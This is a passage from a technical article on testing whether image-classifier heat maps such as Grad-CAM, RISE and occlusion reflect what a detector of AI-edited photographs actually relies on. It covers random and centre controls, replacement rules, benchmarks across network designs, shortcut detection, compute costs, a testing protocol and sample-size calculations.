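| Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 9.8% | 0.1 |

RISE is missing because only five of its 200 maps had any positive values. Its full ranking of the patches still came first in the blurring test on the edited photographs. RISE took 15 seconds per map.

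The maps with the best location scores either failed the blurring test or barely differed from maps that failed it. The edge drawing, which does not use the detector, won the pointing game, and the centre blob almost matched the best pixel precision. Large edits tend to be near the middle, which helps the blob. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble scored 0.336 and the blob 0.290, but on the eight with the largest edits, the ensemble scored 0.743 and the blob 0.925.

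The pooling map that resembles HiResCAM showed the opposite pattern. It passed the blurring test on both sets, although its pixel precision of 0.138 was below the random map's. It may have located the detector's evidence correctly but not the edit. Grad-CAM had the lowest pixel precision in the comparison and also failed the blurring test, so a mismatch between the evidence and the edit cannot explain both results.

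The masks are imprecise. For the photographs with inserted objects, a median of 34.5% of the changed area fell outside the requested mask, compared with about 1% or less for the two tools that repainted an area. The researchers also found that their software had mistakenly stretched each map over the whole photograph, although the detector receives only the central square. Correcting this raised the region ensemble's pixel precision from 0.398 to 0.489 on a larger run with the first-fix detector. Such an error could easily change which of two methods appears better.

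On this detector, the two pooling maps were as fast as the Grad-CAM variants, which needed less than a fifth of a second per map, and they beat the random map on both sets. Speed is the main attraction of the Grad-CAM variants, but it would give a website that checks thousands of photographs a day no reason to choose them here.

### The same maps on the earlier detector

In an earlier run, no map beat the random one on the first-fix detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Its logit was strongly negative before any blurring and stayed negative whatever the researchers blurred. For the same 96 photographs, no RISE mask produced a positive output, so no part of the RISE map was positive.

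| Map, on edited photographs | First-fix detector | Selected detector |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.18 [−0.57, +0.23] | +0.176 [+0.139, +0.220] |
| Attention rollout | +0.24 [−0.04, +0.56] | +0.159 [+0.126, +0.197] |
| LayerCAM | −0.10 [−0.47, +0.21] | +0.025 [−0.007, +0.074] |
| Grad-CAM | −0.17 [−0.59, +0.13] | +0.006 [−0.034, +0.053] |

Occlusion's interval was about ten times as wide on the first-fix detector. Half as many photographs should widen it by a factor of only about 1.4. The scaling may explain much of the rest, because dividing by the difference between the logits of the original and fully blurred photographs magnifies small fluctuations when those logits are almost equal. The researchers' software flags the worst cases, but in a larger run on this detector one map's interval reached −3.7, which would be impossible if the logit always stayed between those two values.

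A detector that never outputs "fake" explains only part of the results, because the first-fix detector did respond to the 60 fully generated photographs. Even there, only two of the thirteen maps with usable results beat the random one, and SmoothGrad barely did. Over the 26 tests on both sets, we would expect 0.65 false passes, and two or more would occur about 14% of the time if the tests were independent. The first-fix results are therefore too noisy to rank the methods, and they are not evidence that Grad-CAM is worse than occlusion.

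The researchers conclude that an attribution ranking is a property of the detector, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that the detector determines whether a ranking can be measured at all. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for the broad claim in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM, using six convolutional networks and four sets of photographs. Rankings for different networks on the same photographs had a rank correlation above 0.8 in only two of 18 comparisons. Changing the photographs while keeping the network design gave five strong correlations out of 18.

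Rankings were much more stable within a single training run. When Duan and colleagues took copies of one network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training, the order of the methods hardly changed. A developer therefore has more reason to repeat the test after retraining a network from scratch or changing its design than after training it for longer.

### Blur and average colour

When the researchers repeated part of the test on the first-fix detector, filling patches with the average colour instead of blurring them, the advantages changed sign.

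| Map | Advantage with blur | Advantage with average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Region occlusion | −0.755 | +2.359 |
| Region ensemble | −0.835 | +1.798 |
| Compact region | −1.055 | +0.781 |
| Centre blob | −0.761 | +1.412 |
| Edge drawing | +0.204 | −0.659 |

The first three maps are the researchers' own region maps. The average-colour run used only 120 of the 368 photographs in the blur run. But the region maps' advantages with blur were still negative on those 120, so the replacement rule caused the change.

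The centre blob reversed along with the region maps. It contains no information about the detector, so its reversal must come from how the detector reacts to a large blurred area and a large flat one. The region maps may have reversed for the same reason, since they also mark connected areas. The edge drawing, made of thin lines, moved in the opposite direction.

All the average-colour intervals include zero, and a few photographs account for most of the averages. Region occlusion's average advantage was +2.359, but its median was −0.077, and it beat the random map on only 53 of the 120 photographs. One comparison between region occlusion and ordinary occlusion was significant, but a single photograph accounted for two thirds of the total. The reversal is a good reason to distrust results that use only one replacement rule, but it does not show that the region maps are better with one rule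 than with the other.

The researchers did not repeat this check on the selected detector, so all the advantages measured on it depend on blur. That probably helps some of the maps, because occlusion and region occlusion are built by blurring parts of the photograph, and the researchers' version of Integrated Gradients starts its path from a blurred image. Attention rollout and SmoothGrad don't use blur and still did far better than the Grad-CAM variants, so the shared use of blur can explain only part of the gap.

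Blur is also an awkward choice for this detector because it erases fine texture, where the evidence is supposed to be, and leaves an unnaturally smooth area that might count as evidence too. Each edited photograph has an unedited counterpart, so a researcher could instead restore the original pixels in the patches that a map ranks highest. This would remove generated content without leaving a smooth area, though the restored pixels would not line up perfectly in photographs where the generator had redrawn the whole frame.

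### Results from other detectors and classifiers

Grad-CAM had mixed results on a second detector of AI-made images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EviDet*, trained a transformer to separate real, fully generated and partly edited photographs. The transformer produces its own evidence map, and training rewards it for relying on the patches the map marks. To compare maps, they suppressed patches inside the network instead of blurring the photograph, and measured how far the probability of "fake" fell.

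| Map | Fall after removing its top patches | Fall after keeping only its top patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.263 |
| Attention | 0.505 | 0.074 |
| The detector's own map | 0.788 | 0.065 |

A good map should have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second. Grad-CAM beat the random map by 0.122 when the top patches were removed, which counts in favour of its causal validity, but it did worse when the network kept only those patches. Zhang and colleagues subtract the second column from the first, which gives −0.087 for Grad-CAM and −0.008 for the random map. Grad-CAM has the lower combined score even though it identified patches that mattered more than average. The table has no uncertainty intervals, and the detector's training gave its own map a large advantage.

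The random map did surprisingly well on the second score. On a version of the detector trained without the special reward, keeping a random 5% of the patches lowered the probability of "fake" by only 0.020. Almost any small set of patches may contain enough evidence, which would support the idea that the evidence is spread out. But the network may also be biased towards "fake" when most of its features are missing.

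The methods rank differently again on detectors of forged faces. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) altered the segments of each face that a map ranked highest and measured the detector's accuracy. With three segments altered, accuracy on one type of forgery fell from 97.8% to 57.1% with Grad-CAM++ and to 68.6% with RISE. Grad-CAM++ beat RISE on three of the four types, though by less than a percentage point on one of them, and LIME beat both on all four. On the marketplace detector, RISE did far better than Grad-CAM++. The results may differ because the evidence in a forged face is more compact, around the mouth or the edge of the face. The comparison included no random map, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if the altered segments had been chosen at random.

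The earlier *EvalAttAI* (2023) also found that Grad-CAM did not consistently beat a random baseline across the networks tested, and that only plain gradients and SmoothGrad did. SmoothGrad therefore passed in both studies, but Integrated Gradients passed only in the later one.

Heat maps have done better on ordinary objects. Kuturin and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Skliarov and colleagues in which several methods beat a random baseline after a correction for multiple tests, and they present their own negative result as one about detecting AI-made images. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* also used blur and 200 images, but Grad-CAM beat a random map on its hand-sign classifier. When the researchers restored pixels to a blurred photograph in Grad-CAM's order, the average class probability was 0.888, compared with 0.605 for a random order,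 and Grad-CAM also won the deletion test by a wide margin. One possible reason for the two studies' opposite results is the location of the evidence, since a hand sign is a compact object that the classifier can hardly name without seeing the fingers. The studies also used different networks and different kinds of random map, which could explain the difference too.

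## Choosing and checking an explanation method

Two groups of researchers compared explanation methods across several network designs in 2026, and neither found a default that works on every network.

### Two benchmarks across network designs

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and seven networks built wholly or partly from transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout.

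Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness correlation by changing 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlating the change in the classifier's output with the importance the map gives those pixels. A perfect map would score 1, but every average was between −0.072 and 0.085. The settings probably explain these low scores. In a 224 by 224 image, 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the total, so changing them barely affects the output. With only 20 changes, the correlation between two unrelated quantities also has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The reported standard deviations for single images were 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance alone would produce. The test was too weak to show whether any of the maps were faithful.

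On a second measure, which occludes 448 pixels at a time, Grad-CAM scored best of all the methods on the ResNet-50 (0.229), where it is exact for the last feature maps. On MaxViT-S, a transformer, it scored −0.093.

The researchers also added slight noise to each image and recorded the largest change in the map, so lower scores mean more stable maps. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on the ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, a transformer with global attention, in which every patch can draw on every other. On Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM. In a rerun on 100 images, a few extreme cases caused much of the instability. The median score for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image scored 523. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 images gave no usable map.

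Nishankar and colleagues blame the denominator in the Grad-CAM++ coefficients, which is 2 + gₖ(i, j) · Sₖ in the simplified form. Under global attention, positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, and dividing by a near-zero number produces an enormous weight. Lerma and Lucas had seen the same fault in rare cases. The rerun used different software and fewer images, and plain Grad-CAM's score on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94. The researchers say this score is sensitive to the software and the choice of layer. Two studies that both report "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16" may therefore describe quite different maps.

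The transformers Swin-B, MaxViT-S and PVT-v2 end in a 7 by 7 grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image turns each cell into a block 32 pixels wide, and the block edges are often visible in the heat map. A viewer could mistake these edges for the outline of the region the classifier used as evidence.

Despite its coarse grid, Grad-CAM did well in the pointing game. Its peak fell inside the object's box in every image on Swin-B and MaxViT-S. But the boxes were so large that a random point would hit them about 60% of the time. When the researchers measured how much of the map's heat fell within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.51 and 0.60 on these networks, compared with 0.18 for a random map. It scored only 0.27 on one version of EfficientViT, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation.

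*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, CVPR workshop, 2026) tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. It ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad came first on a ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, a transformer, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP.

The full score tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* give reason for caution about these averages. Two of the six measures have identical values in every row, so the averages count the same result twice. Some average ranks also differ from those in the main paper. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, the average rank is 2.67 in the main paper and 4.50 in the full tables.

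The separate scores are more informative. This table shows where Grad-CAM ranked among the 11 methods on ImageNet.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1st | 11th |
| ViT-Base | 1st | 4th |
| CLIP | 2nd | 11th |

In Kowsar and colleagues' test, adding back the areas Grad-CAM marked restored the classifier's confidence quickly, but deleting them lowered it slowly. The leaf-disease test had the same pattern, and in that test deleting areas in a random order lowered confidence faster than deleting them in Grad-CAM's order. Kowsar and colleagues had no random-order control, so we can't tell whether random deletion would have done better in their test too.

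The two benchmarks also contradict each other on the stability of SmoothGrad. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, it was the least stable of 11 methods in one benchmark and the second most stable of 11 in the other. Differences in the amount of noise or the definition of stability may be responsible.

No method performs best across all models and measures. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad had the best average rank for pointing, RISE for stability and LIME for compactness. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged only 0.35. The choice of method therefore depends on the network and on what the map is for.

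### Gross errors and object location

A quick check for gross errors, such as a network that relies on the hospital's label on an X-ray, needs a fast method that finds compact cues. Grad-CAM is a sensible choice for a convolutional network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. HiResCAM takes the same amount of computation and is safer if the linear layer has a separate weight for each location.

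A heat map should only suggest what to test next. In the white-square experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, adding the square to the test images made the network that had learned it as a shortcut far more accurate, while a normal network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.5%. This comparison shows, without a heat map, that the first network relied on the square.

Causal validity hardly matters if the goal is only to locate an object. If outlines or boxes are available, training a network on them is a better option than using a CAM method, as Choe and colleagues' comparison showed. If only class labels are available, a CAM method is worth trying, but it should outperform a baseline that places a blob at the center of every image.

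The test should also count the images in which the classifier misses the object. Kuturin and colleagues did this for their region ensemble, scoring every edited photograph that the detector called real as zero. This lowered the ensemble's pixel precision from 0.466 to 0.200 and the centre blob's from 0.462 to 0.175.

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is much harder than confirming a known one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after planting a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

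When the tag was in the image, maps of the networks that relied on it usually marked it, but maps of normal networks also tended to mark it, although those networks ignored it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that the shortcut could not be detected from images without the tag, but their numbers are less clear. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from the shortcut network and a normal network had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which the researchers class as weak similarity. The maps differed, but two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with a method for comparing explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argued that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. However, someone looking for an unknown shortcut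 rarely has a network known to be free of it to compare against.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), including a network with a shortcut. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
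| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people more hesitant, but even those who knew what to look for did not reject the network.

The watermark study by Clark and colleagues helps to explain the false alarms. The watermark received more importance in networks that had never seen one in training than in networks that had learned to use it. Reversing the number scale so that dark pixels had high values didn't change the picture, but it made several methods assign the watermark less importance than the same area without it, so those methods were responding largely to brightness.

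The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes detecting shortcuts with standard explanation software as still difficult, especially for complex shortcuts. Much of the newer work therefore looks for patterns across a whole dataset. An older method, spectral relevance analysis, groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that it struggled when features were complex or when very few images lacked the usual link between cue and class. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also groups maps, to show where shortcuts recur when the cues are unknown and vary between images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable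 Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps in tables of meaningful image regions, which make it easier to notice, for example, that a class depends mostly on the sky.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare three networks. For a chest X-ray classifier that may be using the patient's sex as a shortcut, they would be the classifier itself (T), a similar one trained on data balanced by sex (B), and one trained to predict sex (A). The researchers divide the images into regions, rank the regions by average heat and take the median rank over the test set. They then correlate the networks' rankings. One of their statistics is a partial correlation, which can remove the resemblance that T and A both share with B:

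r = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Suppose T and A have a correlation of 0.6, which looks suspicious, but the correlation is 0.8 between T and B and 0.75 between A and B. The numerator is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so the resemblance between T and A comes entirely from what all three networks share, perhaps a response to the same bright edges.

This method can find shortcuts that people can't see, but it needs labels for the suspected attribute, so someone must first think to test for sex. Achara and colleagues also showed that weakening the regions they identified could reduce the gap for the group on which the network did worst. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than the correlation.

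Other methods don't use heat maps. *DEXTER* (2025) uses an image generator to show which features a classifier uses to recognize a class. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces connections between concepts inside a transformer to find concepts that influence a class but rarely appear with it in unbiased images. It reports such shortcuts for "freight car" and "hummingbird".

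Each of these methods identifies cues that the classifier may rely on. To confirm that it relies on a particular cue, a researcher still has to edit that cue in the image and run the classifier again. Edited images also help correct the classifier. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the most consistently effective correction added edited images to the training data.

### Explaining one decision to the person affected

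An explanation method that does well on average over 1,000 photographs may still be wrong about the one photograph that matters to a customer whose refund a marketplace has refused. Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 people in which uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

It is better to report how editing the photograph changes the classifier's output. For example, the company could say that the probability of "AI-made" fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when it replaced the marked patch, but only to 0.90 when it replaced a patch of the same size elsewhere. The customer can understand this without trusting any mapping method. If no patch has a clear effect, the company should say so. Kuturin and colleagues would present their own map only as a way of locating edits, and did not test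 whether it helps moderators.

### Compute cost

We can compare how much computation the methods need by counting forward passes, which compute the network's scores for an image, and backward passes, which compute gradients. We use Kowsar and colleagues' settings for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM, attention rollout | 1 | 0 |
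| Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, HiResCAM | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 25 noisy copies | 25 | 25 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion, 10 by 10 pixel squares | about 500 | 0 |
| Score-CAM, last layer of a ResNet-50 | about 2,000 | 0 |
| RISE | thousands | 0 |

Timings are harder to compare. Nishankar and colleagues report 27 milliseconds for Grad-CAM, 480 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and 11 seconds for occlusion. But they also measured SmoothGrad as faster than a single plain gradient, which suggests that overheads distort the figures for fast methods. Timings also depend on a method's settings. For a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, Kowsar and colleagues describe 50 steps on each of 25 noisy copies in their main paper (1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes), but 25 steps on each of 5 copies in their supplement (125 of each).

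Testing a fast method such as Grad-CAM takes less compute per image than making an occlusion map. A deletion test with one map, three null controls, two replacement rules and six removal steps needs 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 forward passes per image. Testing Grad-CAM on 1,000 images therefore takes about as many passes as making occlusion maps for 100.

### A test protocol

1. Fix the network, the layer and the target score, along with the software version and the way it crops images. Choose the layer using separate images, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the result.
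2. Confirm that the score responds to the images. Blur each image completely and check that the logit usually falls by a clear margin. If it hardly moves, as with the first-fix marketplace detector, there is little for a map to explain. Decide at this stage how to score blank maps.
3. Make random, centre and edge controls. The random control should remove pieces of the same size as the map does, which shuffling the cells of a Grad-CAM grid achieves. Adapt the edge control to the subject. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, the control subtracts a mammogram blurred at 8 millimetres from the same mammogram blurred at 1 millimetre, which leaves small bright spots.
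4. Run the deletion test with at least two replacement rules, since a single rule can reverse a ranking. Match the amount removed to the likely size of the evidence. The mammography audit removes between 1% and 20% of the breast, because the median lesion covers 1.3%.
5. Subtract each control's score from the map's score on the same image. Average these paired advantages within each scene, then compute the interval by resampling whole scenes, because two edits of one photograph are not independent.
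6. Correct for the number of maps. With 17 maps, the Bonferroni method replaces each 95% interval with a 99.7% interval. If a map has to beat all three controls under both replacement rules, those extra conditions need no correction, because they only make a lucky pass less likely.
7. Set the smallest advantage that matters before looking at any results. This number also determines how many images the test needs.

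### How many images?

In the marketplace test, Grad-CAM++ had a 95% interval of −0.027 to +0.036 on 200 edited photographs. A 95% interval is about 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors wide, so

SE ≈ (0.036 + 0.027) / 3.92 ≈ 0.016

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. The standard deviation for a single image is therefore about 0.016 × √200, or 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage d, a test needs about

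n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · 0.23 / d)²

images. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.02, n is about 1,000. With only 200 images, the chance of detecting that advantage is about 24%.

| True advantage | Images for one map | Images per map when testing 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,100 | 7,500 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.04 | 250 | 470 |

These numbers assume independent images. The number of images needed grows with the square of the interval's width. If shared scenes widened the interval by 64%, as in the worst case in the marketplace study, the test would need 2.7 times as many images.

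### No difference found, or no difference?

An interval that includes zero does not show that a map is as uninformative as a random one. The Grad-CAM++ interval is compatible with an advantage of 0.03 and with a disadvantage of 0.02. To show that two maps perform about equally well, a researcher needs an equivalence test. This test starts from the assumption that the true difference, in either direction, is at least as large as a chosen margin. At the usual 5% level, the data rule out that assumption if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

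The margin can be the smallest advantage that matters. The table shows how to interpret four results if the margin is 0.02. The second and fourth intervals are invented. The table uses 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter than necessary for showing equivalence.

| 95% interval for the advantage | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +0.148 to +0.208 (RISE) | The map has an advantage that matters |
| +0.004 to +0.016 | The advantage is real but too small to matter |
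| −0.027 to +0.036 (Grad-CAM++) | The test is inconclusive |
| −0.012 to +0.010 | The map is equivalent to the random one |

With a margin of 0.05, the Grad-CAM++ interval would lie entirely inside it, and the same data would support equivalence. This is why the researcher has to choose the margin in advance. If the two maps are equal, showing this with a margin of 0.02 and an 80% chance of success takes about 1,100 images.

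A large p-value cannot replace this test. Nishankar and colleagues obtained a corrected p-value of 0.055 for their second faithfulness measure and rightly call the result inconclusive. For faithfulness correlation, they obtained a p-value of 0.57 and take it as support for "a genuine null". But that comparison used only eight networks and a measure dominated by noise, so it could easily have missed a real difference between methods.
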